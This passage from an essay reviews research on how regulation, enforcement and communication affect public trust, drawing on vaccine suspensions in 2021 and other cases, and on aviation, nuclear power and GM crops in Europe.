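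The main result fits the conditions for a reassurance effect, because people already have reason to worry about an unknown firm that asks for their bank details, and state oversight offers them protection. But participants had little else to judge the firm by, whereas real customers can also consider its brand, reviews and friends' experiences. Participants also risked no money or data by saying they trusted the firm.

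In a later experiment, reported in *Do Regulators’ Democratic Qualities increase Willingness to Trust Companies?*, Maman (2022) asked 1,984 people about a similar invented firm and tested four "democratic qualities" of the regulator. Only inclusiveness directly raised trust in the firm. A regulator with all four qualities also raised trust in the firm, but indirectly, by increasing trust in the regulator first.

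### Do tougher penalties earn trust?

Regulators often worry that the public will see leniency as weakness. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024), in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, tested this with 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Each person read about three violations:

- a vegetable grower had used too much of a toxic pesticide because its staff lacked training;
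- a bank had failed to spot money laundering;
- a hospital had kept patients' records on an insecure server, from which hackers stole them.

Most participants then read how the country's real regulator had responded. The researchers randomly varied whether it interpreted the rules strictly or flexibly, whether it imposed a high fine or issued a formal warning, and whether it heard the offender's explanation before deciding. A control group read about the violation and the regulator's general role but not its response. Participants rated the regulator's competence, honesty and concern for the public interest, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

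| Change in enforcement | All sectors | Food safety | Finance | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fine instead of a warning | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Strict instead of flexible interpretation | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Hearing the offender first | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.05 |

The effects of fines and strictness were statistically significant overall but small. By comparison, average trust was 0.88 points higher in the Netherlands than in Israel. Participants who read about any response scored only 0.05 points higher than the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

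Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues emphasize that the effects were inconsistent. Across the 18 combinations of country and sector, the fine significantly raised trust in only six, and strictness did so in four. Much of this inconsistency could be due to chance. Each combination had roughly 850 people, and their answers varied widely, so a true effect of 0.14 points everywhere would reach significance in only about a third of the combinations, as the fine did. The effect of hearing the offender first is more likely to really differ between countries, because it significantly raised trust in two combinations and lowered it in two others.

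The researchers suggest that trust may have a ceiling, since the strongest effects appeared in Israel, where trust was lowest. The finance results do not fit this explanation well, because the fine raised trust in the Netherlands and Norway, the two countries with the highest trust, but had no significant effect in Israel.

In *Effects of regulatory instruments and enforcement styles on citizen trust*, Aleksovska, Grimmelikhuijsen and van Erp (2022) report from the same experiment that the fine changed trust in firms in only one of the 18 combinations, raising trust in food companies in Israel. This does not support the earlier prediction that enforcement lowers trust in the firms it punishes. In practice, however, the public often learns about a violation from the fine itself. The experiment could not show whether learning about violations from a regulator lowers trust in firms, because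 even the control group read about the violation.

People may approve of a punishment without thinking better of the agency that imposes it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people found it less acceptable for a regulator to give an offender time to improve than to penalize the offender later for failing to improve. Those people were judging a decision, and people may form their opinion of an agency over years of news coverage.

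### Explaining decisions and answering criticism

Regulators can also seek trust by publishing their decisions and the reasons for them. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues tested this in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, with 1,546 people in the Netherlands and three real agencies, which supervise schools, health care and financial markets. A control group read only general information about an agency. Four other groups read about a decision to punish an offender or show leniency, with varying detail about how the agency had decided and why.

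Learning about a decision raised trust in the education and health inspectorates but not in the financial regulator. Learning the reasons for the decision raised trust further only for the education inspectorate. The researchers had expected concrete information to replace vague stereotypes of wasteful bureaucrats, and reasons to win over people who disliked a decision. Their results suggest that these effects depend on the field being regulated. Parents may follow an argument about a failing school more easily than one about a lender, although the experiment did not test this.

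How a regulator responds to public criticism may matter more than how it punishes firms. *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance* (Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino, 2023) describes an experiment on regulators facing negative news coverage after an incident. Trust was lowest when the regulator stayed silent.

| Regulator's response | Food safety | Data protection | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
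| Silence | 3.56 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Excuse | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Justification | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.69 |
| Apology | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Promise of future action | 4.06 | 3.83 | 3.66 |

On this 7-point scale, trust was about half a point higher when the agency promised future action than when it stayed silent. That difference is more than three times the effect of a fine in the six-country experiment, though the comparison is rough because the communication experiment used a single case. A promise is also easy to make, and the extra trust is unwarranted if the agency does not keep it.

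### Does trust in the regulator follow from liking the technology?

Even if a regulator gains trust, people may not become more willing to accept the technology it oversees. Trust and acceptance are correlated in surveys, but Poortinga and Pidgeon's analysis of GM food data suggested that trust was a result of acceptance, not a cause.

In the associationist account, people's general feeling about a technology shapes their other opinions, including their opinion of its regulator. In the rival causal chain account, people who trust the regulator see less risk and more benefit in the technology, and therefore accept it.

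On the associationist account, trust and acceptance can be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people's feeling about GM food has a correlation of 0.7 with trust in its regulators and 0.8 with acceptance of the food, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving together perfectly. If this shared feeling is the only connection, trust and acceptance will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The correlation will disappear among people who feel equally warmly about GM food. If trust affected acceptance in some other way, part of the correlation would remain among these people.

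Poortinga and Pidgeon conclude that trust is "an expression or indicator" of acceptability, but their test compares only people who have the same feeling about a technology. If a well-run regulator is one reason people feel comfortable with the technology, that comparison would hide a real effect of trust. Surveys that record feeling and trust at the same time cannot show which came first.

If the associationist account is right, a government could improve its regulator, earn more trust for it and see no change in acceptance. Tougher penalties might not raise acceptance much under the causal chain account either. In the six-country experiment, a high fine raised trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the correlation of 0.56 in the illustration were entirely causal, acceptance would rise by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

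The Israeli experiments show that regulation can sometimes create trust, at least in a firm. Participants were randomly assigned to the regulatory designs, so their existing feelings cannot explain the difference in trust between the designs. Nobody had an opinion of the invented firm, whereas many Britons had strong views on GM food. Better regulation may therefore raise public confidence most while a technology is unfamiliar, and much less once people have taken sides.

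Trust in a regulator also reflects more than people's feelings about one technology. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (2003), Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people viewed the government's handling of five different risks in surprisingly similar ways. If trust depended only on how much people liked a technology, it should have been higher for the more popular ones. Aleksovska and colleagues found that people who trusted others in general also trusted both regulators and firms more. A single agency can do little to change its government's reputation or how readily citizens trust others.

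### When doubt is useful

People can rely on a regulator and still question what it does. The 2003 paper found that answers about risk regulation varied along two separate dimensions: general trust, and scepticism about how officials make policy. Someone can score high on both, which researchers call critical trust. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* examined British opinion around *GM Nation?*, a public debate about GM crops, and found that scepticism undermined trust in some social groups but accompanied it in others. A sceptical answer in a poll therefore does not always mean that someone rejects the regulator.

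*How trust matters for the performance and legitimacy of regulatory regimes* (Verhoest, Maggetti and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes watchful trust, which is high trust combined with vigilance, from good-faith trust, which is high trust with little distrust. The research project behind the study surveyed 1,398 people in nine countries who deal with regulation professionally, such as legislators, officials, and representatives of interest groups and regulated firms. Many trusted their national regulator but also watched for actions by it that might harm them.

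Respondents rated regulation as performing better where relations were watchful. This may be because, as Maggetti and colleagues suggest, blind trust can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. An agency that expects scrutiny has more reason to do its job well. The model by Alalawi and colleagues is consistent with this.

People with more good-faith trust saw regulators as more legitimate, meaning that they accepted the way regulators made decisions, while highly vigilant people saw them as less legitimate. A government that tries to maximize confidence in its regulator could therefore weaken the scrutiny that keeps the regulator effective, but constant suspicion could make even sound decisions hard to defend.

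These findings are correlations between opinions. The respondents rated performance themselves, and nobody checked their ratings against accidents or contaminated food. The respondents were also better placed than the public to watch a regulator. British focus groups cited by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues knew little about what regulators did, although they could form a reasoned view of what regulators should do. Most people can watch regulators only through others, such as journalists, courts and campaign groups.

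### Fracking and a public that doubts the regulator

Fracking extracts gas from shale rock by cracking it with high-pressure fluid. In *Tangled Webs of Trust*, Hawkins (2024) used interviews about shale gas in Britain to study how people decide whether to trust its regulators. She separates competence-based trust, the belief that a regulator can protect the public, from motive-based trust, the belief that it is willing to. Her interviewees judged competence mainly by whether the regulator had relevant expertise, and motives by signs of commitment, independence, predictability and care. The poll reported by Parker suggests that many Britons have motive-based doubts about AI regulation.

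The distinction helps explain why stricter rules may not reassure a doubtful public. If residents think inspectors do not understand shale wells, a tighter limit gives them no reason to change their minds. If they think officials want the industry to succeed no matter what, they may expect those officials to overlook breaches of the new limit too.

Hawkins also points out that official risk assessments often assume that institutions will be perfectly trustworthy. An assessment might call fracking safe if someone inspects the wells properly. A resident who doubts the inspections can accept all the geology and still reasonably conclude that the risk is higher than officials claim.

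Doubt about enforcement can determine whether a rule reassures or alarms someone. In the earlier illustration of the danger-signal effect, a new rule raised the suspected chance of danger from 0.2 to 0.43. Suppose a fracking rule had the same effect and would remove 90 per cent of the harm if inspectors enforced it. Before the rule, perceived risk is 0.2 times the possible harm. For someone sure of enforcement, it would fall to about 0.04 times that harm. Someone who gave enforcement only an even chance would expect the rule to remove 45 per cent of the harm, so their perceived risk would rise to about 0.24 times the possible harm.

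A regulator cannot easily remove such doubts by reforming itself, because people do not judge it in isolation. Hawkins describes a web of trust in which opinions of individual officials, the agency and the wider political system affect one another. One official's evasive answer at a public meeting could damage the agency's reputation, as could distrust of the government, which the agency does not control. The agency's reputation can also improve if residents come to respect the staff they meet.

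Hawkins thinks a regulator probably cannot recover lost trust within the lifetime of a single project, because people need long experience of it performing well in several respects. Bad news may also affect trust more than good news. In a 1993 study of nuclear energy, described in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004), Slovic found that negative events had a much greater impact than positive ones on the trust people reported. The University of York's *Rebuilding Regulatory Trust, but How?* (2026), which presents work by Bernardo Rangoni on European financial regulation, says "surprisingly little" is known about how to repair trust after a crisis.

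## What happens to confidence when a regulator halts a product?

If bad news affects trust more than good news does, halting a product should lower confidence more than approving it raises confidence. Full FDA approval of the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021 persuaded few additional people to get vaccinated. Earlier that year, regulators in Europe and the United States had halted the use of two other COVID-19 vaccines, and many experts expected this to severely damage public confidence.

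Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021 after reports of blood clots in people who had received it. Most EU countries had done the same by 16 March. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) reports that the European Medicines Agency knew of 30 cases among about 5 million recipients. The agency said clots were no more common in vaccinated people than in the general population. On 18 March, it concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, although it left open a link to one very rare type of clot. Most countries resumed within days.

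Leask (2021), in *Restoring confidence after the covid-19 Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine pause*, predicted that the harm to public confidence would be "long lasting and experienced globally". PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* cites commentators who called the decision to pause stupid, harmful and "a magnificent example of European failure". But Martin McKee, a professor of public health, told HuffPost UK in *How Europe’s ‘Batsh\*t Crazy’ Vaccine Delay Could Derail UK’s Unlockdown* that some regulators wanted to look very cautious "because of the need to reassure the public".

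### Did fewer Europeans get vaccinated?

Jain and Lorgelly used difference-in-differences to compare 19 European countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not, over 15 weeks in early 2021. They left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using it, and adjusted for the number of doses each country received. Before the pause, vaccination had been rising at a similar rate in both groups.

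| Share of people vaccinated | Estimated effect of pausing (percentage points) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| First dose, any COVID-19 vaccine | −0.52 | 0.86 |
| Both doses, any COVID-19 vaccine | −1.49 | 0.39 |
| First dose, AstraZeneca | +0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both doses, AstraZeneca | −0.07 | 0.51 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. A P value of 0.86 for a fall of 0.52 points in first doses implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 5. That rules out a collapse in vaccination, but not a moderate fall.

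Vaccination figures are also an imprecise measure of confidence when doses are scarce, as they were that spring. If one person refused an appointment, someone else could take it, so willingness could fall without slowing vaccination. People in the nine other countries had heard about the pauses too. If the news worried them, the comparison would understate the effect.

### A dip in willingness

Surveys from the same weeks do show that people became less willing to be vaccinated. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries, 17 of which had suspended the vaccine. After 16 March, the share who said they were unlikely to accept a COVID-19 vaccine rose by about 7 percentage points more in the suspending countries than in the others. Adjusting for people's trust in institutions and their experience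 of COVID-19 reduces this difference to about 5 points, but the suspensions may themselves have lowered trust, in which case the adjustment removes part of their effect.

The survey recruited people through Facebook advertisements and links shared by friends, so those who answered in late March may have differed from those who answered in February. Before the clot investigation began, hesitancy in the survey, unadjusted for trust, was rising by about 0.8 points a day, or more than 20 points in four weeks. This suggests that the respondents did differ, because public opinion is unlikely to have changed that fast and other data show hesitancy falling.

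*Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) reports monthly surveys in eight countries, matched to each population by age, sex and region. Acceptance of COVID-19 vaccines rose from December until 10 March in every country except the United States. The March round happened to run from 10 to 16 March, the week in which five of the countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine. In those five, acceptance was 11 points lower after 10 March than on that day. In Britain, Hungary and the United States, which did not suspend it, acceptance hardly changed.

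Part of the fall in acceptance came before a country's own suspension, apparently in response to decisions abroad. Acceptance fell another 7 points after people's own government acted. The size of these effects is uncertain because the baseline is a single day with only about 70 respondents per country. By April, acceptance had partly recovered.

A temporary dip would explain why some studies found no drop in confidence. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* compared Danes' answers from before and after the clot reports and found that general willingness to be vaccinated had not fallen. Its first interviews were in February, so it could have missed a fall that only cancelled out the earlier rise. But another Danish survey, with daily data and a simple yes-or-no question, found no dip either. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the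 suspensions made people less sure of their decision without making them refuse vaccination.

### What happened to the AstraZeneca vaccine itself

Many Danes turned against the AstraZeneca vaccine after the halt. In a poll of 1,053 people reported by WDEZ in late March, 33 per cent said they would decline it, but only 7 per cent would decline every COVID-19 vaccine.

Italian vaccination records show a similar pattern in behaviour. The study in VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* compared daily doses of the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines, which had followed parallel trends until Italy withdrew one AstraZeneca batch on 11 March. Italy then halted the vaccine completely for four days. After it resumed, the AstraZeneca vaccination rate was 55 per cent lower than the comparison with Pfizer would predict, and two weeks later it was 58 per cent lower.

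The timing supports the danger-signal effect. The researchers found no significant reaction to news reports about clots that appeared before the official action. People seem to have changed their minds when the health authorities expressed doubt. Attention may also have played a part. Italian searches for "thrombosis" peaked in the week of the suspension, and the gap between the two vaccines was wider in regions that searched more. The gap was narrower in regions with more COVID-19 cases, where people had more to lose by waiting.

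The 55 per cent figure probably overstates the number of people who went without a vaccine, because anyone who switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer would have lowered one line and raised the other. Jain and Lorgelly's finding of no loss for AstraZeneca is harder to reconcile with the Italian result, but their comparison would miss any loss of confidence that also occurred where governments kept using the vaccine.

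Some of this switching was reasonable. Twelve of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study later restricted the AstraZeneca vaccine to older people because the balance of risks and benefits was less favourable for the young. A young adult who waited a week for a different vaccine was doing much what those governments would soon advise. But the risks of one vaccine did not justify refusing vaccination altogether, given how many people COVID-19 was killing.

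### The American pause

On 13 April 2021, US health authorities recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare brain clot. They lifted the pause on 23 April. Willingness to take the vaccine fell abruptly in SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, a continuous survey of more than 40,000 people a week. Jacobson's *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm* (2021) gathered results from several other pollsters.

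| Unvaccinated people or all adults | Before the pause | After it was announced |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted a vaccine: willing to take Johnson & Johnson's | 47% | 19% |
| Undecided about vaccination: willing to take Johnson & Johnson's | 33% | 17% |
| All adults: thought Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe | 52% | 37% |
| All adults: thought Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines safe | Nearly 60% | Almost unchanged |
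| Not ready to get vaccinated: worried about serious side effects | 70% | 81% |

People blamed the vaccine rather than the regulator. In an Axios/Ipsos poll that Jacobson cites, 91 per cent of Americans had heard of the pause, and 88 per cent of those called it responsible. The rise in worry about side effects is harder to interpret, because as willing people got vaccinated, those still unvaccinated would have been more worried on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

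Two studies examined general hesitancy more carefully. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, which ran every two weeks. It applied an interrupted time series, which checks whether an existing trend shifts when an event occurs, and found no significant change in the trend in the share of hesitant adults. However, people who were already hesitant became more concerned about safety and effectiveness. The data ended on 26 April, less than two weeks after the announcement.

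The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* compared vaccine hesitancy before and after the pause in two ways. One comparison used different samples, and the other used the same people interviewed twice, which avoids differences between samples. Hesitancy did not rise in either comparison. It fell slightly among the people interviewed twice, largely because a fair number of those who were hesitant in early April had been vaccinated by the end of the month.

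These averages may hide opposite reactions. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, told Americans about the pause and asked how it affected their trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. Among people who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, 47 per cent said their trust in the system had risen and 13 per cent that it had fallen. Among those who distrusted the CDC, 19 per cent said it had risen and 52 per cent that it had fallen. This fits the earlier prediction that a regulator's action most alarms people who already doubt the regulator.

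But these people were describing how their own attitudes had changed, so response substitution may have exaggerated the contrast. The wording of the question seems to have mattered. In the same survey, 43 per cent of unvaccinated people said the news made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, asked people what they would have thought without the news, the format Graham and Coppock recommend. About three-quarters of their participants reported no change in their intention to take either vaccine. The two samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

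### Two halts that did lasting damage

In July 1999, American health authorities and paediatricians jointly advised reducing infants' exposure to thimerosal, a vaccine preservative that contains mercury, although nobody had established that it caused harm. The CDC's *Impact of the 1999 AAP/USPHS Joint Statement on Thimerosal in Vaccines* records that the two groups recommended postponing the first dose of hepatitis B vaccine, usually given at birth, until babies were two to six months old, unless the mother was infected. *Impact of Thimerosal-Related Changes in Hepatitis B Vaccine Birth-Dose Recommendations* (Luman, Fiore and colleagues, 2004) reports that the authorities lifted the suspension that September, when a preservative-free vaccine became available.

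Vaccination at birth did not recover so quickly. Leask cites an estimate by Luman and colleagues that 750,000 fewer newborns received the vaccine in the year after the suspension ended. This may be weak evidence about parents' confidence, because hospital nurseries had stopped giving the dose routinely and many were slow to start again. They may never have offered the vaccine to some parents who would gladly have accepted it.

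The loss was not permanent. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Newborn hepatitis B vaccination rates decline amid policy shifts* (2026) reports that the share of American newborns who received the dose rose steadily for years to 83.5 per cent in early 2023, then fell to 73.2 per cent by August 2025.

Leask's other example is closer to a loss of public confidence. In 2010, Australia suspended flu vaccination for children under five after more of them than usual had fever-related convulsions. Investigators linked the problem to a single brand, and the programme resumed with vaccines that did not carry the extra risk. In Western Australia, the share of young children who received a flu vaccine fell from 45.5 per cent in 2009 to 7.9 per cent in 2010, the year of the suspension, and recovered to only 17.3 per cent in 2011. Distrust of one brand seems to have spread to the others, but doctors may also have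 recommended the vaccine less often, so it is not possible to tell from these figures alone how much parents' fears contributed.

In both cases, people wanted the product less urgently than in the cases of 2021. During the pandemic, adults had an obvious reason to find another vaccine, while parents of a healthy newborn or toddler could more easily do without one. The Italian finding that the AstraZeneca gap was smaller where COVID-19 was more common is consistent with this explanation.

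### Acceptance today against trust tomorrow

Regulators might conclude that they should keep quiet about possible side effects. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested this option in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read frank descriptions of its good or bad features.

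Frank information about the vaccine's drawbacks lowered people's willingness to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen argues that vague answers make people suspect they are being misled, and that officials cannot easily talk them out of it. Hesitancy that follows frank information is "reason-based", so officials can still respond to it with evidence. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes research on 1.1 million people that fits this view. Most hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines reflected concrete concerns, such as safety or novelty, and many hesitant people chose vaccination as evidence accumulated.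 But Petersen's experiments measured immediate reactions, so the claim that frankness helps in a later crisis is still a prediction.

A smaller British experiment did add a second stage. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, in a version that either sounded certain or acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among people who had read the certain version. The difference in intention was about a third of the typical spread between individuals. If the result carries over from effectiveness to safety, a regulator that has promised perfect safety will lose more trust when it later halts a product than one that has admitted some risk.

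None of these experiments tested a halt. They support telling people about a possible danger, which a regulator can do without halting the product. Britain did this in March 2021, when its regulator reported fewer than one case of the rare clotting syndrome per million people vaccinated and told everyone to keep their appointments. The University of Stirling's *AstraZeneca suspension did not impact vaccine intentions* reports that people in Britain were no less willing to get vaccinated after the European suspensions. Britain had also relied heavily on the AstraZeneca vaccine, so many people there knew someone who had taken it without trouble.

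### What contains the damage?

Substitutes probably do the most to protect confidence in the wider category of product. Americans who avoided the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could choose Pfizer or Moderna, and demand for those held steady or rose slightly. South Africa had no substitute. As PLOS Blogs recounts, it had already decided against the AstraZeneca vaccine because of doubts about its effectiveness against the local variant, and it was using Johnson & Johnson's to protect health workers. When South Africa followed the American pause, it lost two weeks of vaccination at the start of a new wave of infections. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on public confidence, so the case is mainly evidence of the practical harm of having no substitute. Substitutes also don't protect the halted product, and may increase its losses by making it easier for people to switch.

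Jain and Lorgelly attribute the lack of a measurable effect on vaccination to the short length of the European pause and to officials' reassurances. They cannot test this with their data, because the countries they studied paused for about the same time and they excluded the two that never resumed. There is better evidence that a clear ending helps. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) surveyed people in and around Luxembourg. Willingness to get vaccinated was almost 50 points higher among those who answered just after the EMA's press conference on 18 March than among those who answered just before it.

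The true effect was probably smaller. The estimate rests on about 130 responses, and its confidence interval runs from 21 to 83 points. It also implies that only a third of people were willing just before the announcement, in a sample where 83 per cent were willing overall. Most governments restarted vaccination within hours, so the study cannot separate the effect of the agency's announcement from that of the restart. Even so, it suggests that a public verdict from a body outside national politics can quickly reverse much of a fall in general willingness. In Italy, however, demand for the AstraZeneca vaccine stayed low for at least two weeks after a four-day halt. The thimerosal case also shows that the people who deliver a product, as well as those who receive it, need to know when a halt has ended.

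A stated reason helps only if people can judge how serious it is. The American pause followed six reports of clots, but the CDC's web page about it referred to "a small number of reports". Mishra and Dexter showed this text to two groups of unvaccinated adults and asked them to guess the number. In the group recruited for its neutral or negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, 69 per cent guessed 100 or more, as did 47 per cent of the other group. Mishra and Dexter recommend giving the figure, though they did not test whether this would help readers keep more confidence in the vaccine.

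## Do strictly regulated industries end up more trusted?

A suspension can change public opinion within a week, but some industries have operated under strict rules for decades. That gives people time to see how often accidents happen and whether the regulator does its job, and to get used to the rules. Aviation, nuclear power, online services and genetically modified crops in Europe all face strict rules, but public acceptance of these technologies varies widely.

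### Aviation

Regulators must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and pilots, mechanics and airlines also need official approval. Passengers see little of this, but before every flight they see a safety demonstration that explains what to do if the plane comes down on water, and they still fly. Like other routine rules, the demonstration does not signal danger, because it is the same on safe and unsafe planes.

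American airlines carried more than three times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1978. Strict safety rules alone cannot explain this growth, because they were in force throughout. Congress ended government control of fares and routes in 1978, and competition made flying cheaper. Flying also became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

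Airline passengers who know nothing about certification can still see that crashes are rare. The rules probably produced much of that safety record, so it is hard to tell whether people trust the rules or the record itself. A serious failure by the regulator offers a partial test, because it discredits the rules while most planes still land safely.

The Boeing 737 MAX was one such failure. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later. The FAA insisted that it had no basis for grounding the plane, but did so on 13 March.

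Other regulators lost some of their trust in the FAA. They had usually accepted its judgment on American aircraft, but when it cleared the MAX in November 2020, the European agency finished its own review before letting the plane fly again two months later.

American passenger numbers set a record in 2019, even though the MAX was grounded for more than nine months of that year. Passengers may still have been worried, but the grounding had removed the plane they had most reason to fear, and they could fly on other models, much as Americans who avoided the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could choose another. People making long journeys also have few alternatives to flying.

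Polls suggest that accidents are the main threat to confidence. In January 2024, weeks after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air, an AP-NORC poll found that about seven in ten Americans considered air travel safe. The share fell in February 2025, after a collision over Washington killed 67 people, but it was still just under two-thirds. A long safety record seems to protect trust in a technology when its regulator fails, though it is hard to separate the effect of the record from that of people's need to travel.

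### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has rules at least as strict as aviation's, but people have feared it far more. Some of its supporters blame the rules for this, especially the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep exposure below a maximum dose and reduce it further where practical.

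The duty rests on the linear no-threshold model, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* High doses of radiation cause cancer. Below a few hundred millirems, it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a particular cancer. The model assumes that risk keeps falling in proportion to dose and reaches zero only when the dose does:

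extra risk of fatal cancer = β × dose.

International guidance puts β at about 5 per cent per sievert. The accident at Three Mile Island gave about two million people an average of one millirem (0.00001 sieverts) each, so the model predicts 2,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 1 eventual death. Nobody could detect that death among the several hundred thousand people in the same population who would die of cancer anyway. If doses below some threshold are harmless, the accident caused no deaths.

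This could keep people afraid. A model with no safe dose implies that every leak harms someone, and a duty to keep reducing exposure suggests that the present level is still too high. The danger signal would never wear off, because operators can never finish complying.

Several facts count against ALARA as the main cause of the fear. Hospitals work under the same duty, yet patients readily accept X-rays and CT scans, which usually give them far more radiation than a nearby reactor does. McDermott notes that countries around the world have adopted the principle, so it cannot explain why France gets most of its electricity from reactors while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. The American rule is only about 50 years old. By the time it arrived, people had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and had learned from weapons-test fallout to fear invisible contamination.

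Catastrophe seems to frighten people more than the small everyday doses that ALARA governs. In surveys from the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans about 30 activities and technologies. Members of a civic group and college students both expected nuclear power to cause the fewest deaths in an average year, but rated it the riskiest because they were thinking of what a disastrous year might bring.

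American opinion also changed greatly while the duty stayed in place. According to Gallup, support for nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016, then recovered to 61 per cent by March 2025. The 2011 Fukushima disaster may explain part of the fall, and Gallup thought low fuel prices had made nuclear energy seem less necessary. Growing electricity demand and concern about climate change are likely reasons for the recovery. A rule that did not change cannot explain either movement. It could still keep people more afraid than they would otherwise be, and the best way to find out would be to observe a country that dropped the rule.

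The United States may soon provide that test. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), including "science-based radiation limits". In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions become stricter as workers' doses near the limit. The maximum doses would stay the same. McDermott reports that the Energy Department had already abandoned ALARA. The NRC's change was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*).

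There is no good evidence that the overhaul has changed public opinion. Most of the recent rise in support came before Trump's order. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who wanted more nuclear plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in a survey completed in early May 2025, weeks before the order. Any later increase could be part of the same trend.

Abolishing ALARA might reassure people that low doses are harmless if the rule has been frightening them, but people learn little about safety from a decision they attribute to politics or lobbying. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and not lowering safety standards. The government has also said it wants to build reactors faster, which gives doubters another explanation for the change. Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher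 doses, so readers of the article may see the repeal as a loss of protection.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European GM crops do not fit easily with the approval model described earlier. Under rules that took their present form between 2001 and 2003, a company must submit safety studies for each crop, the European Food Safety Authority reviews them, and governments then vote on whether to allow the crop. Food must carry a label if any ingredient has more than 0.9 per cent GM content. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, has become established on European farms, mostly in Spain.

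The strict regime did not persuade most Europeans to support GM food. Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, found in 2010 that opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one and that supporters were not a majority in any member state. In the same year, 66 per cent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients in food. In 2019, 27 per cent named them as a concern, but the two figures are not directly comparable because people were asked about each risk in turn in 2010, whereas in 2019 they chose up to five from a list.

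The opposition can't be blamed on the rules either. Support was already falling in the late 1990s, and several governments blocked new approvals from 1998 until the stricter system was in place. Europeans had recently learned from Britain's mad cow disease crisis that officials could be wrong when they called a food safe. The first GM crops also helped farmers more than shoppers, so consumers were asked to accept a possible risk for little benefit. Public distrust helped produce the strict rules and persisted after they took effect.

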